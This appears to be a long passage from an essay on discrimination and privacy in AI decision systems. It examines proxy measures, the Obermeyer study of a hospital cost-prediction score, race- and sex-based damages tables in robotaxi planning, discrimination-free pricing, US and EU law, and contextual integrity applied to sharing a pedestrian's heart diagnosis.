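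Small groups cause a similar problem. Suppose 1 percent of patients use wheelchairs, and a score sends all of them, and nobody else, to the back of the queue. The result reveals wheelchair use perfectly, but the measure can't exceed 0.081 bits for a group that small. Swisher proposes dividing the measure by the highest value it could take for that attribute. The wheelchair example would then measure 100 percent, against a ceiling of 10 percent. Dividing doesn't help with the ten beds, because the two races are equal in number and the highest possible value is already 1 bit.

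A deeper objection is that the measure detects every disparity, whatever its cause. Suppose 400 of 500 old patients and 100 of 500 young patients have a certain disease, and a hospital gives the only effective drug to all of them and no one else. The result carries 0.278 bits of information about age, the same as in the hiring example, although the hospital relied on a diagnosis and everyone who needed the drug got it. The hospital could probably justify its decision, but it would have to do so for every disease that is more common in one group. A developer who wanted to avoid having to justify each disparity could equalise the results regardless of need. The US government now cites this pressure toward quotas as an argument against disparate impact law.

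Swisher presents mutual information only as a measure of whether a neutral classification substitutes for a protected one, not as a universal measure of fairness. But mutual information can be the same whether the neutral classification is a substitute or reflects a real difference in need. One improvement would be to compare only people with equal need. In the drug example, the figure then falls to zero, as it should. This works only if the hospital can measure need without bias.

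### Comparing one model with another

Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, would judge a model mainly against the available alternatives. Fagan imagines a bank that may not refuse loans because of marital status. Its model predicts defaults from changes of surname and the number of joint accounts, each of which explains half of the variation. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, both facts stop predicting anything, so their predictive power was entirely "proxy power". If another fact, such as military service, predicted defaults equally well and was unrelated to marriage, the bank should use that instead. Fagan's general rule is that the law should favor the model with less proxy power when two models are equally accurate.

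This fits the last step of a disparate impact case, in which the plaintiff proposes a better alternative. Fagan would leave that burden on plaintiffs, provided they can get the data to test the model. Prince and Schwarcz doubt that plaintiffs would find a better alternative. If the protected attribute predicts the outcome, a model that captures it through proxies will usually be more accurate than one that doesn't. Fagan concedes much of this in a footnote, writing that military service could hardly explain defaults so well unless it correlated with marital status.

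Fagan suggests caps on proxy power for cases where removing proxies makes a model somewhat less accurate, and lawmakers would adjust these caps with experience. A small loss of accuracy costs a bank money, but in intensive care it could mean that 73 patients in every 100 survive instead of 74. Lawmakers setting a cap would then have to decide how much discrimination it must prevent to justify one more death.

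### Postcodes, past spending and wheelchairs

Comparing models helps most with postcode. Suppose an ambulance service's model gives some districts lower priority because patients there are less likely to survive. If postcode stops predicting survival when the service adds travel time to the model, it was standing in for distance, and the service can use travel time alone. If postcode still predicts survival, but predicts it less strongly once race is added, part of its predictive power comes from race. The service would then have to look for whatever race is standing in for, such as untreated illness.

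Past spending can pass most of these tests and still do harm, as in the score that ranked Black patients lower by treating spending as a measure of need. Suppose hospitals have spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Past spending will still predict future spending after the developers control for race, so controlling for race may change little. If they also use spending to decide which patients have equal need, the mutual information within each level of "need" could be close to zero. Johnson's historical test would detect the problem if discrimination explains the lower spending. The other tests may miss it because the fault lies in the target variable, which can be wrong even when none of the model's inputs is a proxy.

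Hellman distinguishes a proxy for a protected attribute from a fact that is part of the attribute, since acting on the latter is acting on the attribute itself. Using a wheelchair every day is arguably part of what it means to have certain disabilities, so a score that marked down long-term users would discriminate by disability directly. Wheelchair use and disability don't match exactly, though, because a patient with a broken ankle might borrow a wheelchair for a month. The distinction matters less in British law, because section 15 of the Equality Act also covers unfavourable treatment for something that arises from a disability, unless the treatment is justified.

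### Proxies for health

Unlike race, health is something an AI may have to infer in one setting and ignore in another. A triage model is meant to estimate how ill people are, but a self-driving car in Germany may not value a pedestrian's life less because a stoop suggests poor health. Whether a stoop is an unlawful proxy therefore depends on what the AI is deciding, as well as on how strongly stooping correlates with poor health.

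The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act bars employers and health insurers from using genetic test results or the most obvious substitutes for them, such as family history and visits to a genetic counsellor. This works against a manager who goes looking for a substitute, but much less against a model that finds one in shopping records, especially since the Act doesn't allow disparate impact claims.

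The Affordable Care Act instead lists the facts that may be used. Health insurers that it covers may set prices by only four: how many people the policy insures, where they live, their age and whether they smoke. This leaves almost no facts that a model could use as substitutes for protected ones. Prince and Schwarcz consider this one of the most effective remedies but admit that it makes AI nearly useless for pricing. Insurers can also select customers by means other than price, as one did by using a square-dancing event to attract healthy older customers.

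The liver and kidney scores already resemble such a list, since each is a published formula with a few inputs. Anyone can check those inputs and argue about them, as people did about race. A hospital that replaced the scores with a model trained on complete medical records might save more patients, but it would lose much of that protection.

### Groups that no law names

A model can also disadvantage people who share no protected attribute. Some Dutch car insurers charged more to customers whose house number included a letter, such as 4A. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that these customers may not share an ethnicity, sex or age. They may still find it unfair to pay more because of a fact that seems to have nothing to do with their driving. In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022), Sandra Wachter argues that the law should protect such groups because people can't see or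 control what puts them in one.

Suppose an ambulance service learned from its records that calls from addresses containing a letter, such as 12B, were more often false alarms, and began to answer those calls last. Whether a patient who waited too long could complain of discrimination depends on how the law lists protected attributes.

The EU's equality directives cover only the attributes they list, so the patient would have to show that the rule put a listed group, such as an ethnic minority, at a disadvantage. Article 20 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees everyone equality before the law without listing attributes. The US Equal Protection Clause also lists none, although a government can usually defend a rule about an attribute not on the directives' lists by showing that the rule is reasonable.

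Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights lists attributes such as sex, race and property, then adds "or other status". The European Court of Human Rights reads those words in the light of the listed examples, so they don't cover every possible difference, and a letter in an address might not qualify.

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius favour this middle option for AI, together with a general duty to justify differences in treatment. Victims could challenge a rule about addresses without first proving that it stands in for ethnicity. Courts would demand stronger reasons when a rule resembled discrimination on a listed ground, and over time they could add new grounds, such as poverty. One drawback is that developers couldn't know before training a model which groups a court would later recognise, whereas they can check a closed list. Another is that judges would make choices that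 closed lists leave to legislators.

In rationing, the duty to justify would apply very widely, because every choice between patients draws some distinction. This should not be too burdensome, since a hospital ought to know why its score uses each fact. Accuracy would often, but not always, be a sufficient reason. In an example from Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, an electricity company finds that 5 percent of one group leave unpaid bills averaging €1,000, and it demands a €1,000 deposit from everyone in the group. The prediction is correct, but the average loss is only €50 per customer, and 95 percent of the people who pay the deposit would never have missed a bill. Under a closed list, a court may never consider whether the deposit is proportionate.

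## Does leaving race, sex or age out of the system solve the problem?

A model may still predict the wrong thing after developers delete a protected attribute and even every proxy for it. In the United States, predicting a seemingly neutral quantity such as medical cost or legal liability can bring race or sex back into a system that has neither as an input.

### A score that predicted spending

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and a dedicated team of nurses. Places are limited, so hospitals use commercial scores to decide who gets one. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used score at a large academic hospital. The researchers could see the score's inputs, the quantity it predicted and what later happened to the patients, which is unusual for outsiders.

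The score's developers had deliberately left race out. They used age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, medications and past costs to predict what each patient's care would cost in the coming year. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3 percent and asked doctors to consider anyone else above the 55th percentile.

The sample included 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The score predicted spending about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But the score badly understated how ill Black patients were compared with white patients. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8.

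The two results fit together because hospitals spent less on Black patients than on others who were just as ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of insurance can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, such as difficulties with transport, work and childcare, mistrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the causes, a model that predicted spending accurately would underestimate how ill Black patients were.

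To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. No real score could match that, because the simulation compared patients by illnesses that doctors recorded after the score had ranked them. The researchers also trained three new models on the same kind of data, again without race, which give a better idea of what a hospital could achieve.

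| What the model predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The new model also found more illness, and was worse only at finding expensive patients. The score's manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that, at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed the target to a mixture of health and cost, the excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758.

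The score was unfair even though it left out race, and it could be repaired without adding race. But the researchers needed to know patients' race to discover the fault.

Doctors had corrected little of the racial disparity. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who entered the programme. The share would have been 18.3 percent if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9 percent if it had picked those with the worst predicted health from the same score bands.

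Since then, other researchers have used the case to test ways of catching such faults early. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a method called AEquity could identify the least biased of the three targets from the records of only 1,024 patients. The case also helped prompt the federal rule on hospitals' decision tools.

### What an injury costs the company

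A robotaxi company might set its planner to minimise the compensation it expects to pay. That target doesn't include anyone's race, sex or age, but the compensation depends on how courts value injuries.

American courts try to put an injured person back in the position they would have been in without the accident. To estimate future losses, experts consult tables of average wages, length of working life and life expectancy. Many of these tables give separate figures for men and women, and some also for racial groups. The tables matter most when the victim is a child, who has no earnings record.

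*Biased Damages Awards* (Dominioni, 2018) shows how much damages can differ between groups for a two-year-old who will never be able to work. It multiplies each group's average income in 2015 by 35 years of work.

| Child | Average yearly income of the group | Lost earnings |
|---|---|---|
| White boy | $60,448 | $2,115,680 |
| Black boy | $38,846 | $1,359,610 |
| White girl | $36,275 | $1,269,625 |
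| Black girl | $30,710 | $1,074,850 |

Adults with the same job can also get different amounts. PropertyCasualty360's *It's Hard to Have a Discussion About This* (2022) gives the example of a manager who dies in an accident. His estimated lost earnings are $2,069,865 if he is white and $1,666,297 if he is Black, because the tables list shorter life expectancies and fewer years of work for Black men.

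Life-expectancy tables also affect the estimated cost of future medical care, where the sex difference is reversed. Avraham (2015), in *Is Race- and Sex-Based Targeting Efficient?*, supposes that a one-year-old needs treatment costing $2,000 a year for life. Compared with a white boy, a Black boy would receive $11,000 less and a white girl $9,600 more.

The published version of that paper, Avraham and Yuracko's *Torts and Discrimination* (2017), argues that the tables encourage companies to target people by race and sex. "Targeting" means shifting accident risk from one group to another, without wanting anyone to be hurt. In his draft, Avraham imagines a school-bus company that sends its safest buses and best drivers to white boys' schools, and its worst to Black girls' schools. The number of accidents could stay the same while the company paid less in damages.

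Some economists would call it efficient to move risk toward people who earn less. They would argue that this reduces the total economic loss if compensation equals what the victim would have produced, and that taxes are a better tool for reducing inequality. Avraham replies that the tables rely on old data from a period when the gaps were narrowing, and that they predict badly for any one child. He adds that the company's saving is not a saving for society, because victims bear the cost. But Dominioni notes that Avraham and Yuracko found it extremely hard to prove targeting inefficient on standard economic assumptions.

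But the efficiency debate can't settle how a car should choose between people. Even if the economists are right, a planner that follows their reasoning spares people in proportion to their expected future earnings, which is a value weight.

Suppose a driverless van must swerve left, with a 6 percent chance of hitting a white boy, or right, with a 10 percent chance of hitting a Black girl. Both children are two years old. A child who was hit would survive but never be able to work, and the company would owe only lost earnings.

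- Left: 0.06 × $2,115,680 = $126,941
- Right: 0.10 × $1,074,850 = $107,485

The van goes right because that is cheaper. In 1,000 such emergencies, going right would injure 100 girls, while going left would injure 60 boys. Under the target, an injury to the girl counts about 0.51 times as much as one to the boy. If courts awarded both children $1.5 million, the expected costs would be $90,000 on the left and $150,000 on the right, and the van would go left.

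The van's software could behave this way without any input for race or sex. A model trained on the company's past settlements could learn from camera images which victims cost the company less, and could learn more easily in which districts crashes cost it less. Software that assigned vehicles to routes might then send the ones with the oldest sensors to those districts, even if nobody at the company knew why. In a 2019 review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Jennifer Wriggins describes the same incentive for a delivery company choosing where to send its riskiest drivers.

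Minimising compensation can also lead a planner to choose the more deadly collision, because a court may award less for a death than for an injury that needs decades of care. In many states, a jury that learned of such a choice could add punitive damages, but that threat is effective only if someone discovers the choice.

### States that restrict the tables

Judges have occasionally refused to use race-based figures. In *McMillan v. City of New York* (2008), Judge Jack Weinstein held that the Constitution forbids a court to reduce a Black man's compensation because Black people on average die younger. In 2015 he barred an expert from testifying that a boy was less likely to get a degree because he was Hispanic. Yuracko and Avraham's *Valuing Black Lives*, which Wriggins reviews, would extend this reasoning to every race-based table. It argues that strict scrutiny applies because the tables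 classify people by race and a court that relies on them acts for the state.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 41* (2019) forbids courts to reduce damages for lost earnings because of race, ethnicity or gender. California was the first state to pass such a law, according to Stanford Law School's *California Bars the Calculation of Tort Damages Based on Race* (2019). The Legislature's drafts of the bill cited a survey in which nearly half of forensic economists considered race and 92 percent considered gender.

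New Jersey followed in January 2022 with a law, *Prohibiting discrimination in calculation of certain damages*, that also forbids courts to rely on statistical tables alone unless all parties agree. The District of Columbia has a similar rule, *Calculating economic damages*, for cases still open on 23 February 2023. But most states still accept race-based tables, according to *Reconsidering the Use of Race-Based Norms in Estimating Future Earnings Capacity*. French and Italian courts use tables that don't distinguish by race, and Dominioni finds that sex plays only a minor part there.

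The American reforms would change the van's choice between the two children, but they leave other differences in place. None of the three laws lists age or disability. They cover lost earnings but not the life-expectancy tables used to calculate the cost of care. If a paralysed pedestrian needed care at $50,000 a year, someone with 50 years left to live would cost the company $2.5 million and someone with 12 years left $600,000. A planner that minimised compensation would in effect give the older person a value weight of 0.24, even before counting lost wages. Courts can still consider what an adult victim earned, so the company would still pay less for injuring a poor person than a rich one.

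German law would probably forbid such a planner when lives are at stake, because its weights depend on age.

### Using the attribute to correct the system

If leaving an attribute out can't guarantee fair results, developers might do better to use it. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Hellman argues that using protected attributes can make an algorithm both more accurate and fairer. One reason is that the same fact can mean different things in different groups. The creatinine result used in the liver score, for example, means different things for women and men.

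In a 2022 article, "The Input Fallacy", the law professor Talia Gillis rejects the belief that a lender can keep race from affecting the price of a loan by leaving it out of the data. In earlier simulations of mortgage lending, Gillis and the economist Jann Spiess found that removing race barely changed the gap between groups in predicted default, because the other inputs carried much of the same information. Gillis proposes that regulators test whether a lender's model produces similar prices for similar borrowers.

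Other methods use the attribute in training and then neutralise it. Pope and Sydnor's correction, which earlier removed the influence of age from walking pace, is the simplest. In 2022 the actuaries Mathias Lindholm, Ronald Richman, Andreas Tsanakas and Mario Wüthrich published a more general version called discrimination-free insurance pricing. They start from the observation that a model without the attribute still guesses it:

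blind estimate = sum over groups of (estimate for a person with these facts in that group × the group's share among people with these facts)

If most people with certain facts are women, the blind estimate for a man with those facts leans toward the figure for women. The discrimination-free estimate replaces the second factor with a share that is the same for everybody:

discrimination-free estimate = sum over groups of (estimate for a person with these facts in that group × the group's share of the whole population)

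The model needs to know people's group during training. When it later prices a new customer, it needs only the customer's other facts.

This method doesn't always help a hospital repair a score. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are Black and half are white, and the hospital wants to predict how many times each patient's illnesses will flare up next year. Its only input is whether each patient's past spending was low or high. Black patients make up 60 percent of the low spenders and 40 percent of the high spenders. All the numbers are invented.

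| Expected flare-ups | Low past spending | High past spending |
|---|---|---|
| White patients, true average | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Black patients, true average | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Blind estimate | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Discrimination-free estimate | 2.25 | 4.25 |

The blind estimate for low spenders is 0.6 × 3.5 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 2.5. The discrimination-free estimate is 0.5 × 3.5 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 2.25.

The hospital has one place left in its programme and must choose between a Black patient with low past spending and a white patient with high past spending. The Black patient is likely to be sicker, with 3.5 expected flare-ups against 3.0. But the blind model scores the white patient higher, at 4.0 against 2.5. The discrimination-free model also scores the white patient higher, by a wider margin. The blind model's scores for low spenders were somewhat higher because many of them were Black, and the correction removed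 that increase.

Only a model that uses race when it ranks the two patients would choose the sicker one. Neutralising suits cases where the law bars the attribute from counting at all, such as pricing a European woman's car insurance, but it is the wrong remedy when the attribute shows that another input is misleading. A direct measure of illness, such as recent blood tests, might solve the hospital's problem without either method.

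### The case for blindness

People who want to leave protected attributes out can point to later work on the same hospital data. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) uses a synthetic version of the data, which Obermeyer's team had released to protect patients' privacy. It compares two models trained to predict cost, the flawed target. One used 150 inputs, including race, sex, age and past spending, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model identified more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it selected more Black patients, however many places the programme had.

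More information made the results worse because it helped the model predict the wrong outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give an example from policing. Two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed district. That person has probably committed fewer offences, since police there catch a larger share of offences, yet is more likely to be arrested again. A model that predicts arrests will therefore use the district to raise the person's score, but a model meant to predict crime should use it to lower the score. Developers should drop an input if, with the other inputs held fixed, it is linked to a higher chance of the outcome the model predicts but a lower chance of the outcome that matters, or the reverse.

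This gives only limited support for blindness. The smaller model left out past spending as well as race, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of removing race alone. The rule also depends on an assumption about the real outcome, which developers usually can't observe. When the target differs from the real outcome only by random error, extra information generally helps.

A more practical argument for leaving these traits out is that patients can check whether a ban on using them is followed. If designers instead use a statistical correction, patients have to trust that the designers knew which group differences were real. Designers have been wrong before, as with the race multiplier in the old equation for estimating kidney function. A correction that fits the average Black patient may also be wrong for a recent immigrant from Ethiopia.

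These are good reasons to keep race out of the finished score, but not out of the testing.

### Is the correction itself discrimination?

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the US Supreme Court struck down the admissions systems of Harvard and the University of North Carolina, which counted race as one factor among many. The Court reasoned that because places are limited, favoring some applicants for their race disadvantages others. Harvard is private, but it takes federal money, so the Court applied the constitutional test to it through Title VI. The same test applies to a private hospital that takes federal money, and its beds are limited just as university places are.

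The Court has not decided what this means for software. Much probably depends on the stage at which race is used. If a hospital added points to Black patients' scores as it ranked them, two people with identical records would get different results because of race, and a court would apply strict scrutiny. The hospital would have trouble passing that test, because Obermeyer and colleagues showed that changing what the algorithm predicts can remove most of the bias without racial points.

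A model that uses race in training and neutralises it afterwards is harder to classify. Two patients with identical records get the same score, whatever their race. Swisher relies on this kind of distinction to defend a ceiling on how much a system's results may reveal about race, arguing that it limits the system's design and gives no individual a benefit or burden because of race. He also cites *Inclusive Communities*, in which the Court approved of removing "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers", but admits that a hostile court might disagree. Such a court could quote the warning in the *Harvard* opinion that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly."

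A hospital that switches its target from cost to illness is trying to find the sickest patients, which it would have reason to do even if everyone were white. That purpose also makes the change much easier to defend than a ceiling like Swisher's, which exists to change how results relate to race.

In *Ricci*, the Court faulted New Haven for discarding exam results after the test was given, but said that Title VII lets an employer consider beforehand how to design a test so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. By analogy, retraining a hospital's score before it is used may also be legally safer than reordering patients who are already waiting. The pending case about school admissions in Montgomery County could limit this freedom to make changes in advance if the Court makes neutral rules easier to challenge.

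Courts apply weaker constitutional tests to sex and age than to race, so developers have more freedom to use those traits. The liver score, for example, corrects for sex, and that kind of correction would be the most open to legal challenge if it used race instead.

### What the EU lets developers collect

In Europe, a developer who wants to check a system for racial bias first needs legal grounds to hold data about people's race. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, forbids organisations from processing data about ethnicity, health, religion or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. Ordinary privacy rules cover data about sex and age.

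Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, created an exception for finding and correcting bias. It let providers of high-risk systems, which include software for emergency triage, process the restricted data when strictly necessary. They had to show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymous records, would not be effective. They also had to limit access, keep the data from other organisations, record why they needed it, and delete it once they had corrected the bias. Self-driving cars were largely outside this exception because the Act leaves them to separate vehicle legislation.

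The 2026 Digital Omnibus amendment moved the exception to a new Article 4a and widened it. The exception can now also cover systems that are not high-risk, and organisations that use AI, not just those that supply it, but they must still show that the processing is necessary. A hospital that buys a score can therefore test it on its own patients without relying on the supplier.

The exception lets developers process the data for this purpose only, and it doesn't override discrimination law. It suits discrimination-free estimates, which need the attribute only in training. A score that adjusted each new patient's result by ethnicity would still need the data after the Act required the developers to delete it.

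## Does it matter where the information came from?

Most discrimination laws list protected attributes, and a system that weighs one of them faces the same rule whether the fact came from a medical record, a shop or a camera. Few of these laws make the rule depend on what the fact is used for. The EU's exception for bias testing does, so a hospital may use its patients' ethnicity to check a score for bias but not to rank anyone.

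Under the theory of contextual integrity, passing information from one party to another is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. A hospital may therefore be entitled to a fact about a patient that a car should not have access to, even if the fact is true and would improve the car's predictions.

### Five parameters

*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) set out the theory to explain what is wrong with watching people in public places, where they have no secrets to protect. It builds on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea of "spheres of justice", which holds that each area of life has its own rules for sharing things out, and that an advantage in one area, such as money, shouldn't buy an advantage in another, such as votes. Each area also has its own rules for information. For example, it is normal to tell a doctor about your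 physical condition but not your salary (Zimmer, 2005, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*).

In the fuller version of the theory, Nissenbaum (2010), in *Privacy in Context*, rejects the view that privacy is a right to control information or to restrict access to it. It is a right to appropriate flow. A complete description of a flow has five parameters:

- the subject, whom the information is about;
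- the sender;
- the recipient;
- the type of information; and
- the transmission principle, which is the condition on which it passes, such as in confidence, with consent, for money or under a warrant.

Changing one parameter can make a flow of information inappropriate. Bit by Bit's *Privacy* points out that many people wouldn't mind if their doctor sent their records to another doctor, but would object if the doctor sold them to a marketing company. The transmission principle is the easiest parameter to overlook. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, writes that you can see a passer-by who sees you, but you can't see who is behind a street camera. This is her reply to people who defend the cameras by saying that any passer-by could see the same thing.

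The theory has two stages for judging a flow of information. The first is to compare the flow with the established norms of the setting and presume that any departure is a violation unless it can be justified. The second is to consider whether it is justified, because a new flow may be better than the old norm. This means weighing who gains and who loses, then wider values such as fairness and freedom, and finally the purposes of the setting.

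### A heart condition on its way to a car

Suppose Nora is 60 and has a weak heart. She tells her cardiologist about her symptoms. The clinic sends the diagnosis to an app that reminds her to take her pills, and the app passes it to a robotaxi as she is about to cross the road. Nora is the subject of the information at every step.

| Step | Sender | Recipient | Type of information | Transmission principle |
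|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nora | her cardiologist | symptoms and history | in confidence, for treatment |
| 2 | the clinic | the app company | diagnosis and prescriptions | at Nora's request, for reminders |
| 3 | the app company | the robotaxi company | diagnosis | automatically, when a car comes near |

Medical confidentiality exists to protect the first step. The second step involves a company that has taken no medical oath, but the company does a job that a nurse might do, so the step fits the norms of healthcare as long as the company keeps the diagnosis to itself. According to Nissenbaum, nearly all privacy policies let a company hand over its data in a takeover. If the app's policy does too, a company that bought the app would get Nora's diagnosis without asking her.

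The third step clearly violates the norms. The diagnosis is the same, but it has a new sender, recipient and transmission principle, and it has moved from healthcare to traffic. Road users know what they can see of each other, such as speed, direction or a white cane. They don't learn a stranger's diagnosis by driving past, and Nora learns nothing about the health of the people in the car. It makes little difference if she once tapped "agree" on the app's terms, because consent is only one possible transmission principle, and on this theory it can't make every flow appropriate.

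### What if the car would spare her?

The breach is harder to condemn if it would save Nora's life. Suppose the robotaxi must swerve left, with a 10 percent chance of hitting a stranger, or right, with an 8 percent chance of hitting Nora. If hit, the stranger has a 20 percent chance of dying and Nora has a 30 percent chance because of her heart. (All the numbers are invented.)

Like the planner that ignored the older pedestrian's age, a car without information about Nora's heart condition steers toward her, because it is less likely to hit her than the stranger on the left. In 1,000 such emergencies, 24 people with her condition would die. A car with that information would steer left, and 20 strangers would die instead.

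The flow would therefore save four lives in every 1,000 emergencies, which counts in its favour at the second stage. But it helps Nora by harming the stranger, who never agreed to anything. It also protects only people carrying the right phone, and not someone just as frail who left theirs at home.

The purposes of healthcare weigh more heavily against it. Nissenbaum argues that patients who fear where their information will go may lie to their doctors, move between doctors or stay away, which can endanger other people's health as well as their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy and Medicine* reports that philosophers of medicine broadly agree that confidentiality benefits both individual and public health. Nora might not mind if every car used her diagnosis to protect her, but a planner that minimised lost years of life could use the same message to steer toward her,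 and she can't tell which kind of planner an approaching car has.

The disclosures would also vastly outnumber the emergencies. If 300 robotaxis pass Nora each day, her app reveals her diagnosis about 110,000 times a year, in case one of them ever has to choose between her and someone else. Saving four lives in every 1,000 of these very rare emergencies does not justify that many disclosures.

A narrower flow of information could keep much of the benefit. Nissenbaum notes that regulators can adjust any of a flow's five parameters instead of simply allowing or banning it. Nora's phone could send "please leave extra room" instead of a diagnosis, and only when she switches the signal on. The car would have to delete the message after passing. Like a white cane, the signal would make cars slow down without revealing much or endangering anyone else. Using it to choose between Nora and the stranger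 would be different, because she can't consent to a risk on his behalf. That use might also be illegal in Germany, on the stricter reading of the ban on weighing personal characteristics.

If the car hits Nora anyway, her phone should send her heart diagnosis to the ambulance crew. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, give confidential sharing of health information with emergency services as an example of a sensitive flow that people largely accept. The car had no claim to the diagnosis a second before the crash, but the crew will be treating her.

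### What discrimination law misses

Using an attribute can violate contextual integrity even if no discrimination law protects that attribute. Suppose the robotaxi company buys bank data and gives people in debt a lower value weight because they are less likely to hire a good lawyer. Neither British nor federal American discrimination law covers poverty. But the company would still violate contextual integrity, because customers gave the bank that information in order to borrow money, not to help decide whom a car should hit. Walzer's idea leads to the same conclusion, since wealth would be buying physical safety.

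The theory also applies to groups that marketers invent. Nissenbaum discusses "rural everlasting", a data broker's label for older, less educated people with little wealth who live in the countryside. The label combines age, education, wealth and location. Age is a protected attribute in some settings, but the other three usually are not.

It can also permit the use of a sensitive fact in one setting and bar it in another. A hospital with one free bed needs Nora's diagnosis to estimate her chance of survival, and receives it under much the same conditions as her cardiologist did. Discrimination law can reach similar results through exceptions and justifications, but only law by law and only for the attributes it lists.

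Contextual integrity has a gap too, because it focuses on how information moves more than on how the recipient uses it. A patient may properly write her race on a hospital form, but discrimination law forbids the hospital from then ranking her lower because of it. The theory may also miss what was wrong with the ambulance service that answered calls from addresses like 12B last, because callers have to give their address to get help.

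The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add use as a sixth parameter, and she writes that she is "increasingly persuaded", because one company can buy another and so acquire data that the two could not lawfully have exchanged. Harm tradeoffs provide a stronger reason, since a planner that uses Nora's diagnosis to estimate her injuries receives the same flow of information as one that uses it to give her life less weight. Writing the use into the transmission principle, as in "for reminders" or "only for braking", partly solves this problem, but only if someone can check what the software does.

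### Facts inferred from other facts

A car might not need the app, because it could guess Nora's heart condition from other data. Nissenbaum describes such guesses as steps up a "data food chain", in which a system derives higher-order facts from lower-order ones. For example, an insurer might buy a fitness company's records of customers' weight, exercise and step counts, and use them to predict which customers have heart disease.

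Companies tend to assume that if they hold raw data properly, they may infer whatever they like from it. Nissenbaum compares this to defending a fertiliser bomb on the grounds that each ingredient is harmless. People who let a fitness company count their steps have not agreed to let an insurer learn about their hearts. Nor do the norms for medical information automatically apply to step counts. Each new flow of information needs its own assessment, whatever can be inferred statistically. Sometimes the right response is to restrict the raw data, as the United States did with Social Security numbers once criminals were using them to commit fraud.

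Suppose a car's camera shows Nora stopping for breath. The car may use her slow pace, which any driver would notice, to predict when she will clear the lane. But if it infers from her pace that she has heart disease, it has produced medical information about her, and her presence on a public street doesn't make that appropriate.

The theory has more trouble with what Nissenbaum calls data primitives, such as pixels and location coordinates. Norms apply to facts that mean something to people, and a pixel means nothing by itself. She compares data primitives to a mark in wet sand, which someone interprets as a footprint and may then interpret as the footprint of an escaped prisoner. A neural network that turns camera images directly into steering may treat frail people differently without forming anything that corresponds to "heart condition", which leaves no step where the medical norm could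 be applied. *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) lists the theory's weakness on inferred and fine-grained data as one of its major limitations. Nissenbaum accepts the difficulty but argues that rival theories only postpone it. Someone who defines privacy as secrecy or control must still explain which data deserve protection, and can't do that without saying what the data mean.

In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) dispute the view that rules about types of data are pointless because AI can infer everything from everything. They argue that many of these inferences are poor. One problem is "conceptual overfitting", or forcing a complex idea onto whatever data are easy to get. In one well-known study, researchers gave online workers a depression questionnaire and then trained a model to predict the results from the colours in their social media photos, whereas a clinician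 would use interviews, medical history and examinations. Another problem is "proxy hopping", in which a system infers one thing and then uses it to infer another. For instance, it might infer walking from a phone's motion sensor, and then emotion from walking. Errors can build up at each hop.

A car that inferred heart disease from a pedestrian's gait, and then risk of death from heart disease, would be proxy hopping. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 pedestrians have heart disease, and the model correctly classifies 80 percent of those who have it and 80 percent of those who don't. It would flag 40 people correctly and 190 wrongly. Only 17 percent of the people the car protected as heart patients would have heart disease, and someone else would bear extra risk each time it protected one of them.

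### Unjust, disputed and missing norms

Norms may become established only because they suit powerful people. Nissenbaum gives established norms the benefit of the doubt because she presumes they reflect a settled compromise between many interests. She grants that critics may call this naive, and hopes the second stage of her analysis will expose norms that are merely "the tyranny of convention".

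In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis (2025) doubts that this would work in court, even with neutral judges. The two sides would disagree about the setting before they got to the norms. Followers of the theory compare a Google search to research in a public library, but Google could say that its users are customers. Similarly, Nora would call her diagnosis a medical confidence, while the robotaxi company would describe the setting as a road safety network in which everyone shares data to prevent crashes. In the second stage, the judge must balance values such as freedom, efficiency and security, which the theory doesn't rank.

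Diamantis expects companies to win over time. A company that loses to a consumer can bring back the practice in a slightly different form, but if the company wins, the practice spreads, people get used to it, and it becomes one of the norms the theory presumes to be right. If cars read pedestrians' diagnoses for ten years without a successful challenge, Nora's objection at the third step would be much weaker.

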